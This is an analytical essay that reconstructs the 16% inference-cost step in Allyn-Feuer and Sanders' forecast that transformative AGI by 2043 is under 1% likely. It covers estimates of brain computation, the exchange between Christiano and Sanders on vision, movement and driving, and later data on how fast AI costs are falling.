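# The inference-cost step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast of transformative AGI by 2043, and the objection from falling AI costs

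## The forecast and how its 16% is calculated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do roughly the full range of human work. Forecasts of its arrival vary enormously, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they define AGI differently. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) use a demanding definition. They estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human tasks, at roughly the cost of a human or less, and at scale.

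Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 by multiplying ten probabilities. The lowest of the ten, 16%, is the chance that running such an AI will cost less than $25 for each hour of human work it replaces. Critics objected to that number in particular, because AI keeps getting cheaper and 2043 is a long way off.

Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and was director of AI product at the drug company GSK when the essay came out. Sanders, a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, noted that the essay does not reflect OpenAI's views. Sanders' doctorate in applied physics was on technologies that might replace today's silicon transistor. Both backgrounds are relevant to the 16%, which depends on one guess about how much computing a brain does and another about how cheap chips will get.

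### The contest and the $25 bar

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered the essay in the AI Worldviews Contest, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) launched in March 2023. The contest offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change the minds of the organisation's staff about AI. The essay addressed one of the contest's two questions, how likely it is that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% (Open Philanthropy, 2023), so the essay's estimate of 0.4% is about 25 times lower than the lowest of these and over 100 times lower than the highest.

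Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' essay was not among the six winners of the contest, which drew 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who also wrote about timing and argued that financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years. A second prize went to David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, which has a similar title but a different subject. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked a different set of winners, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the losing essays.

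The contest's definition of AGI matters more because the $25 figure comes from it. Open Philanthropy meant "something like" AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do almost any economically or strategically valuable task for about what a human would cost, or less. In the same notice, it called AGI a notoriously thorny concept and welcomed essays built around related concepts such as human-level AI, since its real interest was the existential threat from advanced systems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept to the strict wording. They call the result transformative AGI and stress that it is a much higher bar than massive progress in AI. A superhuman AGI that was very expensive to run would not meet it, nor would a cheap one that was brilliant at some jobs but useless at others.

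Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set "roughly human cost" at $25 an hour, or $50,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, which is a modest full-time salary in the United States. The rate applies to a human-equivalent hour, meaning the AI work that replaces one hour of a person's work, however long the AI takes. If an AI writes in two minutes a report that would take a person an hour, the relevant cost is that of running the AI for two minutes.

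The forecast sets a strict test for transformative AGI. If an AI could do any job in 2043 for $250 an hour, companies would use it in place of their most expensive specialists, and the world would probably look very different. But the AI would still fail the test, because a person would be cheaper for most work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do expect stunning advances in AI over the period, and they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%.

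### Ten factors

Here are the ten factors, with the product worked out line by line.

| Factor | Probability, given the factors above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
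| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost factor lowers the forecast more than any other, taking the running product from 24% to under 4%. All five derailment factors together only cut it to a bit more than a third of what it was. Those five are also less pessimistic than they look. The 70% for wars, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, rather than the chance of peace until then, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think most wars would not cause such a delay.

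Every number in the middle column is a conditional probability, the chance of an event given that certain other events have happened. Without the conditions, the multiplication would be valid only if the ten events were independent, and they aren't. For example, if AI became cheap and capable, investors would invest heavily in chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. They based their 46% for chips and power on a world already on track for transformative AGI, and would have given a substantially lower figure otherwise. They also admit that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to get a small number, so the method is fair only if they have missed no alternative route and have properly accounted for the conditions at each step.

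The 16% for the cost factor is conditional on the algorithms existing and on AGIs being able to learn faster than people do. It therefore doesn't include doubt about whether anyone will work out how to build AGI, which the first factor covers. The cost factor covers the cost of inference, which means running a trained AI model to do work, as opposed to training it. It can be called the inference-cost step.

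### What a brain's worth of computing cost in 2023

The calculation starts with the human brain, the one system known to do all human work. Computing speed is measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is one basic step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. From an argument about neurons and synapses, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPS. (The notation 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros.)

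Next comes the price of that much computing. The benchmark is the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, made by Nvidia. The authors credit it with about 1e15 useful FLOPS at a cost of $2.50 an hour. Matching the low end of the brain estimate then takes 100,000 chips, and matching the high end takes a million:

- 100,000 chips × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour
- 1,000,000 chips × $2.50 = $2.5 million an hour

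So if AGI needed as much computing as this estimate assigns to a brain and ran on 2023 hardware, an hour of its work would cost 10,000 to 100,000 times too much. That is a shortfall of four to five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The gap could close if computing gets cheaper or if AGI needs less computing than the brain estimate suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign a probability distribution to each possibility.

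Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how much more computation a dollar will buy in 2043 than it bought in 2023 because of better hardware. They give a 2% chance to no improvement, 50% to a tenfold gain, 40% to a hundredfold gain, 6% to a thousandfold gain and 2% to a larger one. On these numbers, better chips alone won't lower the cost enough, since even after a hundredfold improvement, computation equivalent to a human brain's would cost $2,500 to $25,000 an hour.

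Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the computation AGI might need into ten bands, each an order of magnitude apart, and give each band a 10% probability. The bands run from a hundred-thousandth of the brain estimate to ten thousand times it, or from about 1e16 to about 1e25 FLOPS. They put 40% of the probability on AGIs that need more computation than a brain because they are guessing about the AGIs that might exist by 2043, which they expect to be inefficient compared with later ones.

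This flat distribution allows for uncertainty of about a factor of a billion, but the answer still depends heavily on its centre, which is the brain estimate. The distribution also has to account for all software progress between 2023 and 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a single spread for where things will stand in 2043, rather than building it up from a yearly rate of algorithmic improvement.

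### Getting to 16%

The calculation below reconstructs the published 16% from the two distributions. It uses the upper end of the 2023 cost, $2.5 million an hour, for one brain's worth of computing, because that figure yields 16% and the lower end does not. It also treats the last 2% of the hardware distribution as a ten-thousandfold gain.

In the cheapest band, AGI needs only a hundred-thousandth of the brain estimate, and an hour of its work costs $25 on 2023 hardware. Any hardware gain brings that below $25, and the chance of at least a tenfold gain is 98%. In the next band, an hour costs $250 on 2023 hardware. A tenfold gain only brings that down to $25, so getting below $25 takes at least a hundredfold gain, which has a probability of 40% + 6% + 2% = 48%. The remaining bands work in the same way.

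| Computation needed, relative to the brain estimate | Cost per hour on 2023 hardware | Chance of ending below $25 | Chance of ending at $25 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | $25 | 98% | 100% |
| 1/10,000 | $250 | 48% | 98% |
| 1/1,000 | $2,500 | 8% | 48% |
| 1/100 | $25,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 1/10 | $250,000 | 0% | 2% |
| Equal | $2.5 million | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 10,000 times (four bands) | $25 million to $25 billion | 0% | 0% |

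Each band has a 10% chance of being the true one, so the probability of ending below $25 is

0.1 × (0.98 + 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.02) = 0.156, or 15.6%,

which rounds to the published 16%.

The last column of the table gives a different answer. Several combinations land at almost exactly $25, for instance a hundred-thousandth of the brain estimate with no hardware gain, or a ten-thousandth with a tenfold gain. Leaving them out gives 15.6%. Counting them as successes gives

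0.1 × (1.00 + 0.98 + 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.02) = 0.256, or about 26%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that software and hardware together must improve by "5 or more orders of magnitude", and five orders of magnitude below $2.5 million is $25. Read literally, that condition has a probability of about 26%, not 16%.

This is less of a mistake than it may sound, because the bands are a factor of ten wide. An entry of "$25" covers everything from about $8 to about $79, a range that extends both below and above the threshold. Counting half of the borderline probability would give about 21%, and counting all of it would give 26%. The choice has little effect on the forecast, since even 26% would raise the final 0.4% only to about 0.6%. Still, the 16% is at the bottom of the range that the paper's inputs support, and its second digit is not meaningful.

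Because the ten bands are equally likely, each extra order of magnitude of hardware gain brings one more band under the line and adds ten percentage points. The average gain in the hardware distribution is 1.56 orders of magnitude, or roughly 36-fold, which gives the 15.6%. If the brain estimate were ten times lower, with the same spread around it, the probability would also rise by about ten points. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range goes down to $250,000 an hour, and starting from that figure instead of $2.5 million gives about 26% on the strict count and about 36% on the generous one.

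### What the 16% already allows for

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they are at least 99% sure that if AGI does become cheap enough by 2043, the reason will be that it needs far less computation than a brain. They don't claim that AGI has to imitate a brain neuron by neuron, so replying that engineers will find something more efficient doesn't answer their argument.

The reconstruction supports them. Nearly all of the 16% comes from cases in which AGI needs a ten-thousandth of the brain estimate or less and chips have improved by a fairly ordinary amount. Of the 15.6 percentage points, 9.8 come from the band at a hundred-thousandth of the brain estimate, 4.8 from the band at a ten-thousandth, 0.8 from the band at a thousandth, and 0.2 from the band at a hundredth. Cases in which AGI needs a tenth of the brain estimate or more contribute nothing.

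Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do allow for efficient algorithms. They put about 30% on AGI needing a thousandth of the brain estimate or less, and about 20% on a ten-thousandth or less. A stronger objection is that these percentages are too small. The bottom band, 1e16 FLOPS, is the output of ten H100s, which together cost $25 an hour in 2023 at the essay's prices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 10% chance that human-level work needs so little compute. Someone who puts the chance at 50%, because they distrust the brain estimate or expect twenty years of better software to matter more, could keep the rest of the method and get a very different result.

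## How much computation human-level work needs

Most published estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower than the figure behind the 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from one of these, 1e15 FLOPS, and multiply it by at least 100,000. At 2023 prices, 1e15 FLOPS cost $2.50 an hour, a tenth of the $25 threshold, so the whole shortfall that engineers would have to close in the inference-cost step comes from the multiplication.

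### From 1e15 to 1e20

The 1e15 figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used it in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the world. Estimates of this size are based on the brain's synapses, the junctions through which one neuron passes signals to another. A brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and a typical neuron fires about once a second. If a computer needs one or a few arithmetic steps to reproduce what a synapse does with each signal, it needs roughly 1e15 steps a second for the whole brain.

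Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this leaves out most of what neurons do. They add three orders of magnitude because a neuron is more complicated than a single unit in an artificial neural network. They add two more for the computation that goes on between firings, since a neuron keeps receiving and combining signals while it is silent. The product is

1e15 × 1,000 × 100 = 1e20 FLOPS,

and their range extends one order of magnitude above that. There is another way to get the same answer. In a later discussion Sanders agreed that the estimate amounts to about 1e6 FLOPS for every synapse, and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses at 1e6 each come to 1e20 to 1e21.

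The factor of 1,000 is based on an experiment in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They trained artificial networks to predict when a detailed computer simulation of a rat cortical neuron would fire, given the signals arriving at its synapses. Predicting the firing to the millisecond took a network with five to eight layers and about 1,000 units in all. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

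A cortical neuron is complicated, and a model that treats it as one simple unit misses a lot. But the experiment measured the computation needed to imitate a neuron, which may be much more than the computation needed to do the neuron's job. Brains are also inefficient at imitating computers. A person with pencil and paper needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, but that doesn't make a pocket calculator equivalent to 86 billion neurons. Sanders made a version of this point against his own estimate, saying that it may take many artificial units to imitate one synapse, but it probably also takes many synapses to imitate one artificial unit. He added that a smaller network might have worked and that nobody had found it.

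### Carlsmith's lower figure

Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, studied this question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 1e15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 1e21 is less than 10%. Cotra took her 1e15 figure from his work, so the two estimates are not independent.

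Allyn-Feuer and Sanders centre their range on the brain estimate, which is at the top of the range Carlsmith took seriously. Carlsmith thought 1e15 would probably be enough, which is below even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' lowest band.

Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough with the right software, which he said might be very hard to write, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are guessing what the inefficient early AGIs of 2043 would need. That is a fair reason to put some probability on AGIs that need more computation than a brain, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate for the brain itself, as the factor of 100,000 does. On Carlsmith's central figure, an early AGI that used a thousand times as much computation as a brain would still need only 1e18 FLOPS.

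### Why synapses might be complicated

The most detailed criticism came from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had posted the essay, that the running-cost section was probably the part he was most sceptical of.

Christiano objected on biological grounds that a synapse's complexity need not be computation. He took the essay's main argument otherwise to be the question of why a synapse would have so many proteins if it weren't computing something elaborate. He answered that synapses work under many constraints and have many functions besides computing, since they also have to grow, repair themselves, and run on very little energy.

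Christiano also found the implied design strange. If each synapse does a million operations a second and each neuron sends about one pulse a second, then nearly all the brain's computing happens locally, and the parts exchange almost none of the results. Engineers rarely build computations that way, and Christiano said he had seen no candidate explanation of what all that local computation might do. He thought 50% confidence in the essay's picture of neurons was more reasonable, even before considering how well AI had done with less computation.

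Sanders repeated that AGI need not simulate neurons precisely. On LessWrong, another discussion site, he said that he and Allyn-Feuer used the brain as a starting point for guessing how much computation AGI will need, then applied a "giant confidence interval" in both directions. He called this estimate the most uncertain part of their analysis and said they were open to changing it.

This reply addresses the width of the distribution but leaves its centre unchanged. In his next comment, Christiano asked why, if precise simulation isn't needed, the computation required for a fairly precise model of a neuron should be the measure of what the neuron contributes. He asked for the missing steps in the argument. Sanders replied with a list of reasons why the figure might be too high, which is to his credit, but he didn't supply those steps.

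The two also argued about energy. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3e-21 joules at room temperature. Christiano supposed that each floating-point operation erases at least 16 bits. A brain doing 1e20 operations a second would then erase 1.6e21 bits a second and use at least 5 watts on erasure, nearly half its power by his estimate. He gave this calculation to explain why he had thought Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed that brains run at the limit, and asked whether he had made a mistake. At the upper end of the brain estimate, the same calculation gives about 48 watts, more than twice the roughly 20 watts that a whole brain uses.

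Sanders, who had studied the limit for his doctorate, denied that brains operate near it and rejected the 16 bits. He argued that a computer that multiplies A by B and keeps both A and the product loses almost no information, because dividing the product by A recovers B. He's right that multiplication doesn't require erasure, and brains don't use floating-point numbers anyway, so the energy argument can't refute the brain estimate. But it does mean that anyone who defends the top of the range has to suppose that brains use much less energy per operation than any digital chip.

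### What machines do with much less

The biology may stay unsettled for a long time, but the estimate can be tested another way. If a brain's worth of work takes 1e20 FLOPS or more, a task that occupies a known share of a brain should take about that share of 1e20. Christiano asked whether this gave a sane answer for any measurable task, and offered several where he thought it didn't.

The first example was vision. By the essay's numbers, replicating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used. But machines already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks, and Christiano knew of none where they could plausibly be six orders of magnitude short.

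Sanders used the same example to argue the opposite. He understood from a quick search that roughly half the brain takes part in vision. If machines had solved vision, he reasoned, AGI should need only about twice as much computing as vision does, and in 2023 AGI didn't feel nearly that close. He concluded that visual benchmarks capture only a small part of what the visual brain does. That is plausible for tests in which a program picks a label for a photograph, but the part would have to be very small to account for a factor of a million.

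Movement gives a cleaner comparison, because small animals have small brains and biologists have counted the neurons. Christiano judged that learned controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial units could make robots walk and grasp about as competently as insects. At 1,000 units per neuron, 300,000 units equal 300 neurons, about as many as the nematode worm *C. elegans* has. Including the further factor of 100 for activity between firings reduces that to three neurons. A fruit fly has more than 100,000. By the essay's conversion rate, these controllers should have performed worse than a worm, but their performance was closer to a fly's.

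He added that the hand-designed control systems in Boston Dynamics' robots seemed to move better than small animals do, using roughly one operation per synapse of the animal they resemble. While discussing cars, Sanders similarly conceded that although much of a person's brain may be used for getting around, animals with far smaller brains walk perfectly well, so a crude version of the skill must need much less computation.

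Christiano wrote that the essay's view implied that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. Sanders replied that they did not believe this, and Christiano withdrew the comparison as unfair. He kept the converse argument, that if "people use a giant brain for this job" is a reason to expect that automating the job takes a giant computer, the same inference applies to vision, where it had already failed. He also wondered whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were thinking of the hardest profession instead of the typical one.

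The forecast's best defence may be that engineers first automate the tasks that need the least computation, so the tasks machines have already mastered are bound to be ones that need less than expected. Transformative AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, including whatever turns out to need the most computation. The examples from vision and movement are therefore biased evidence, and it would be a mistake to apply their full factor of a million to everything. But some of these tasks occupy large parts of the brain, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at them. If the conversion rate is wrong by several orders of magnitude for these tasks, it is hard to see why it should hold for work like accounting.

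### The case of driving

Sanders and Christiano argued longest about the example of driving, which Sanders had raised as evidence that AI learns slowly. Christiano replied that driving uses many of the things brains are good at (perception, prediction, planning and control) and suggested counting it as a tenth of a brain, or 1e19 to 1e20 FLOPS on the brain estimate. He thought existing self-driving cars used about 1e14 FLOPS, at least 100,000 times less.

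He then repeated the argument with an assumption more favorable to the essay, that a brain's work could run on 1e17 FLOPS. He read the essay as giving this less than a 15% chance. A tenth of that amount, 1e16 FLOPS, is still a hundred times what the cars had. Someone who believed the essay's numbers should be shocked if cars could drive at all on so little hardware, however much data they learned from. He argued that such a person could not treat the slow progress of self-driving as evidence about anything else, because too little computing power would already explain it.

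Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps they should update on it, though he was resistant. He replied that the cars of 2023 couldn't do everything a human driver does. They struggled with crowded parking lots, heavy snow, unusual signs, unmapped roads, and a firefighter waving them around a burning car. They had also needed millions of miles of driving on real roads and billions in simulation, whereas a teenager needs a few dozen hours. He wrote that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain and robust driving 10%, and that the missing abilities could require orders of magnitude more computation, but that he really didn't know.

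Sanders also tested the essay's method on driving. He assumed that driving takes 1% of the brain's computation, or 1e18 to 1e19 FLOPS, and widened the range to between 1e14 and 1e23, as the essay does. He thought a forecaster using that range in 2010 would have been "surprised but not stunned" to learn that, after 13 years of work, about 1e14 FLOPS was enough for driving that was still worse than a person's. Sanders admitted that his reasoning was motivated, but concluded that the method would have made reasonable predictions.

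It would have barely survived. The true figure, 1e14, was at the very bottom of a range nine orders of magnitude wide, and only because he had cut driving's share of the brain from Christiano's 10% to 1%. With 10%, the same widening gives a range of 1e15 to 1e24, which excludes 1e14. One result at the edge of a distribution proves little, but vision and movement also come out on the low side, and no task raised in the exchange came out on the high side.

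Sanders' point about training is better. Developers can often reduce the computation a system needs to run by training it for longer. A driving program that needs only 1e14 FLOPS after billions of practice miles is therefore weaker evidence that human-level work needs little computation than one that needs 1e14 after a hundred miles, because many jobs offer no equivalent of a billion practice miles. Sanders gave the example of a swimming instructor. For such jobs, developers may be unable to build a system that runs on so little computation, even if one is possible in principle.

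To his credit, he said in advance what would change his mind, and most of it has a date of 2030:

- If robotaxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations, he would become more sceptical of AGI by 2043.
- If they are common across the United States but rare in the rest of the world, and few people own a self-driving car, he would stay where he was.
- If they beat people on a wide variety of measures and not only on crashes, he would raise his estimate.
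- If they can quickly learn new areas and new rules, so that they spread rapidly from country to country, he would be surprised and raise it a lot.

He expected an outcome close to the second. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that in 2030 a tourist would still drive better than an AI in an unfamiliar city. On LessWrong he predicted that 2030 would bring no AI driver that works in any country and none that can get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it away. Cruise, whose driverless taxis he was riding around San Francisco in 2023, lost its funding from General Motors in December 2024. At the end of 2025 Waymo, the leading American operator, was selling driverless rides in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This was a large advance on 2023, but it matched the slow, city-by-city rollout he had forecast, so by his own test he had no reason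 to revise his view in either direction.

### How far the estimate could move

Some critics thought the cost question was already settled. One reader on LessWrong proposed that a transformative AGI might run on 32 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of AI chip, at 87 cents an hour each, or $27.84 an hour in total. The reader put the probability for the whole step at 100%. Sanders answered that nobody knows whether 32 chips would be enough. He was right to object, since the whole argument depended on the number 32 and the reader had given no reason for it.

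Matthew Barnett argued the objection more carefully. Sanders had commented on Barnett's forecast, which was based on trends in computing, that the first AGI would quite likely be very expensive and uneven, and might need years or decades of improvement before it changed the economy. Barnett thought a prohibitive running cost unlikely. He started from Carlsmith's 1e15, which even at 2023 hardware prices would cost about as much as a human wage, and gave three reasons the requirement could be lower. Intellectual work may need only the cerebral cortex, which has 14 to 16 billion neurons, about a fifth of the brain's total. Natural selection also strongly disfavors delaying adulthood, so the brain probably gets less training than its size could use, and Barnett guessed that it is 2 to 10 times larger than necessary. Finally, research on how best to scale up language models implied that running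 costs grow roughly as the square root of training costs, so a model with 100 times the training budget costs about 10 times as much to run.

Together, the discounts for the cortex and for training come to a factor of 10 to 50, or one to 1.7 orders of magnitude. The cortex discount is probably too large, since most neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of inputs each, so the cortex's share of the synapses must be well above a fifth. Barnett said he was unsure how many synapses the cortex has. The discounts matter much less than his starting point, because choosing Carlsmith's figure over the brain estimate changes the result by five or six orders of magnitude.

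A commenter on the EA Forum reached the same conclusion by experimenting with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' online calculator. The result depended surprisingly heavily on the two lowest bands of computation. Those bands are defined relative to 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPS, a figure that is hard-coded into the calculator and labelled as a human brain, so most users would enter their views about brains without noticing that they had accepted a particular, rather high estimate of the brain's computation. The commenter guessed that the probability would rise by a factor of two or three if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included their own uncertainty about that figure.

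Uncertainty about the brain estimate raises the step's probability even when the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, because success lies in the lower tail. The method that reproduces the 16% can be used to check this. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be three orders of magnitude too high or three too low. In the first case the step's probability is about 46%. In the second it falls almost to zero and can't fall further, so the average is 23%. With five orders of magnitude each way, the average is 33%, double the published figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can reply that their ten bands are already meant to cover this uncertainty. Christiano objected that the same bands also have to cover twenty years of better software, and that they are too narrow for both.

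Sanders eventually said he could be "pretty easily persuaded" to lower the estimate a bit. Besides the two doubts about imitating neurons, he raised a third, that a neuron able to fire 100 times a second doesn't convey that much information. This third doubt might lower the estimate by one order of magnitude. He wrote that a reduction of one or two orders would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability. The table extends his calculation to larger reductions and keeps the rest of the method unchanged, including the 40% chance that AGI needs more computation than a brain.

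| Brain estimate (FLOPS) | What would justify it | Chance that AGI costs less than $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1e20 to 1e21 | The published estimate | 16% |
| 1e19 to 1e20 | Sanders' concession, low end | 26% |
| 1e18 to 1e19 | Sanders' concession, high end | 36% |
| 1e17 to 1e18 | No thousandfold factor for complex neurons | 46% |
| 1e15 to 1e16 | Neither of the two added factors | 66% |

The thousandfold factor is the hardest entry to defend, because it assumes that doing a neuron's work takes as much computation as imitating the neuron, and the comparisons with vision, insects and cars all count against that. Removing the factor raises the step's probability to about 46%, nearly three times the published figure, with no change to the assumptions about how fast AI gets cheaper.

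## How fast AI work gets cheaper

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* includes a yearly rate of improvement for chips but none for software. Critics thought this omission led Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to badly underestimate how cheap AI would become. Most price data since 2023 support the critics, because better software has cut the cost of AI work much faster than better chips have.

### Slow chips and expensive electricity

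Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measured hardware progress by comparing Nvidia's H100 with the A100, released about three years earlier. The H100 delivered about 2.1 times as much computation per dollar, a gain of roughly 27% a year. Graphics chips had improved at nearly the same rate, 26% a year, between 2006 and 2021. If the 27% rate lasted 15 years, a dollar would buy about 38 times as much computation. They stopped at 15 years because manufacturers would need the last five years before 2043 to scale up production. One EA Forum commenter noted that the trend comes close to a hundredfold gain over two full decades. At 27% a year, the gain over 20 years is about 119-fold.

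Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected progress to slow, and the chip industry mostly agreed. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had fit 74% to 88% more transistors into the same area with each of three successive generations. It forecast gains of only 30% for its 2023 generation and a little over 10% for 2025. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw more room for improvement in chip design, where engineers might get about seven times as much arithmetic from each transistor over 15 years.

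Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered energy a much harder problem than manufacturing. An H100, with its cooling and other equipment, uses about 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, only 4% of its $2.50 hourly rental price. But at the high end of the brain estimate, an AGI would need a million H100s. Their electricity would cost $100,000 an hour, which would make the AGI 4,000 times too expensive even if the chips were free. Cheap fusion power wouldn't solve this, because each AGI would draw about a gigawatt, and 100 million of them would use roughly as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

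This argument depends almost entirely on the brain estimate. At 10 cents per chip-hour, $25 pays for an hour's electricity for 250 H100s, which provide 2.5e17 FLOPS. If human-level work needs much less computation than that, electricity is a minor expense even on 2023 chips. Electricity is also still a minor expense for the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *The finances of AI* that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the construction cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost.

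Computation per dollar may also understate how much chips have improved for inference, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures measure capacity, not its cost, so they can't replace the 27%, but they suggest that 27% is a little low for inference.

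### What the critics said about software

Several critics based their arguments on existing AI. One wrote on the EA Forum that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced text for much less than it would cost to pay a person $25 an hour to write similar content. Another said that inference costs were already plummeting as algorithms improved. The LessWrong reader who priced an AGI at 32 A100s was certain that the cost step would succeed, and Sanders replied that "100% feels overconfident".

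Sanders was right about that. GPT-4 was cheap at the work it could do, but it could not do most human work, so its price is weak evidence for the price of a system that can.

A better objection is based on the fact that the 16% is conditional on a working AGI that learns faster than people. An EA Forum commenter asked why such a system wouldn't make itself cheaper, and pointed out that DeepMind's AI had just discovered faster ways to sort data. Christiano thought thousandfold efficiency gains over 20 years were common in software and machine learning. That is about 41% a year, faster than the hardware trend.

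Sanders expected AI to speed up research, but roughly in line with the gains programmers already get from better tools. If AI automated half the work at OpenAI, he said, its 400 or so employees could do the work of about 800, but the other half would soon hold them up. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments and pay for the computers to run them. He doubted that even a human-level AGI at human cost would change much at first, since companies could already hire millions more smart people to work on AI and choose not to.

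The point about experiments is good. The point about hiring is weaker, because AI companies pay their best researchers far more than $25 an hour, which suggests that they can't find as many as they want. A commenter added that an AGI could work around the clock and that its owner could copy it at will. A better reason for doubt is that an AGI costing $1 million an hour could hardly do much to lower its own cost until something else had lowered it. Cheaper, less general AI could do some of that work, and Sanders agreed that it would help.

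Sanders made his largest concession while discussing self-driving cars. He wrote that he and Allyn-Feuer "should have spent some pages modeling rates of AGI progress", because the computation an AGI needs will "decline rapidly over time". He expected an AGI built in 2035 to be less efficient than one built in 2042.

### Thirteenfold a year, or much less

The fastest estimated decline comes from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) identified the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks (standard tests for AI) covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), expresses the same rate as a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023.

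Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. Costs fell slowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home graphics card trail the best models of any kind by a year or less on several measures.

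Prices can fall because of technical progress or because a company accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated what it cost to run benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Among models with the best score for their price, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

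They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to the same open model compete with one another, so they can't charge much more than the computing costs. These models became about 4.6 times cheaper each year. After removing the contribution of better chips, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. This estimate is highly uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold on the science exam.

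The rate also depends on the level of performance. On the science exam, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The evidence is weaker for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, which is much closer to paid work than answering exam questions. The central estimate there was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but the data were too sparse to rule out no progress.

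Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token (the small unit of text by which companies charge) changed at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. None of the decline happened in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

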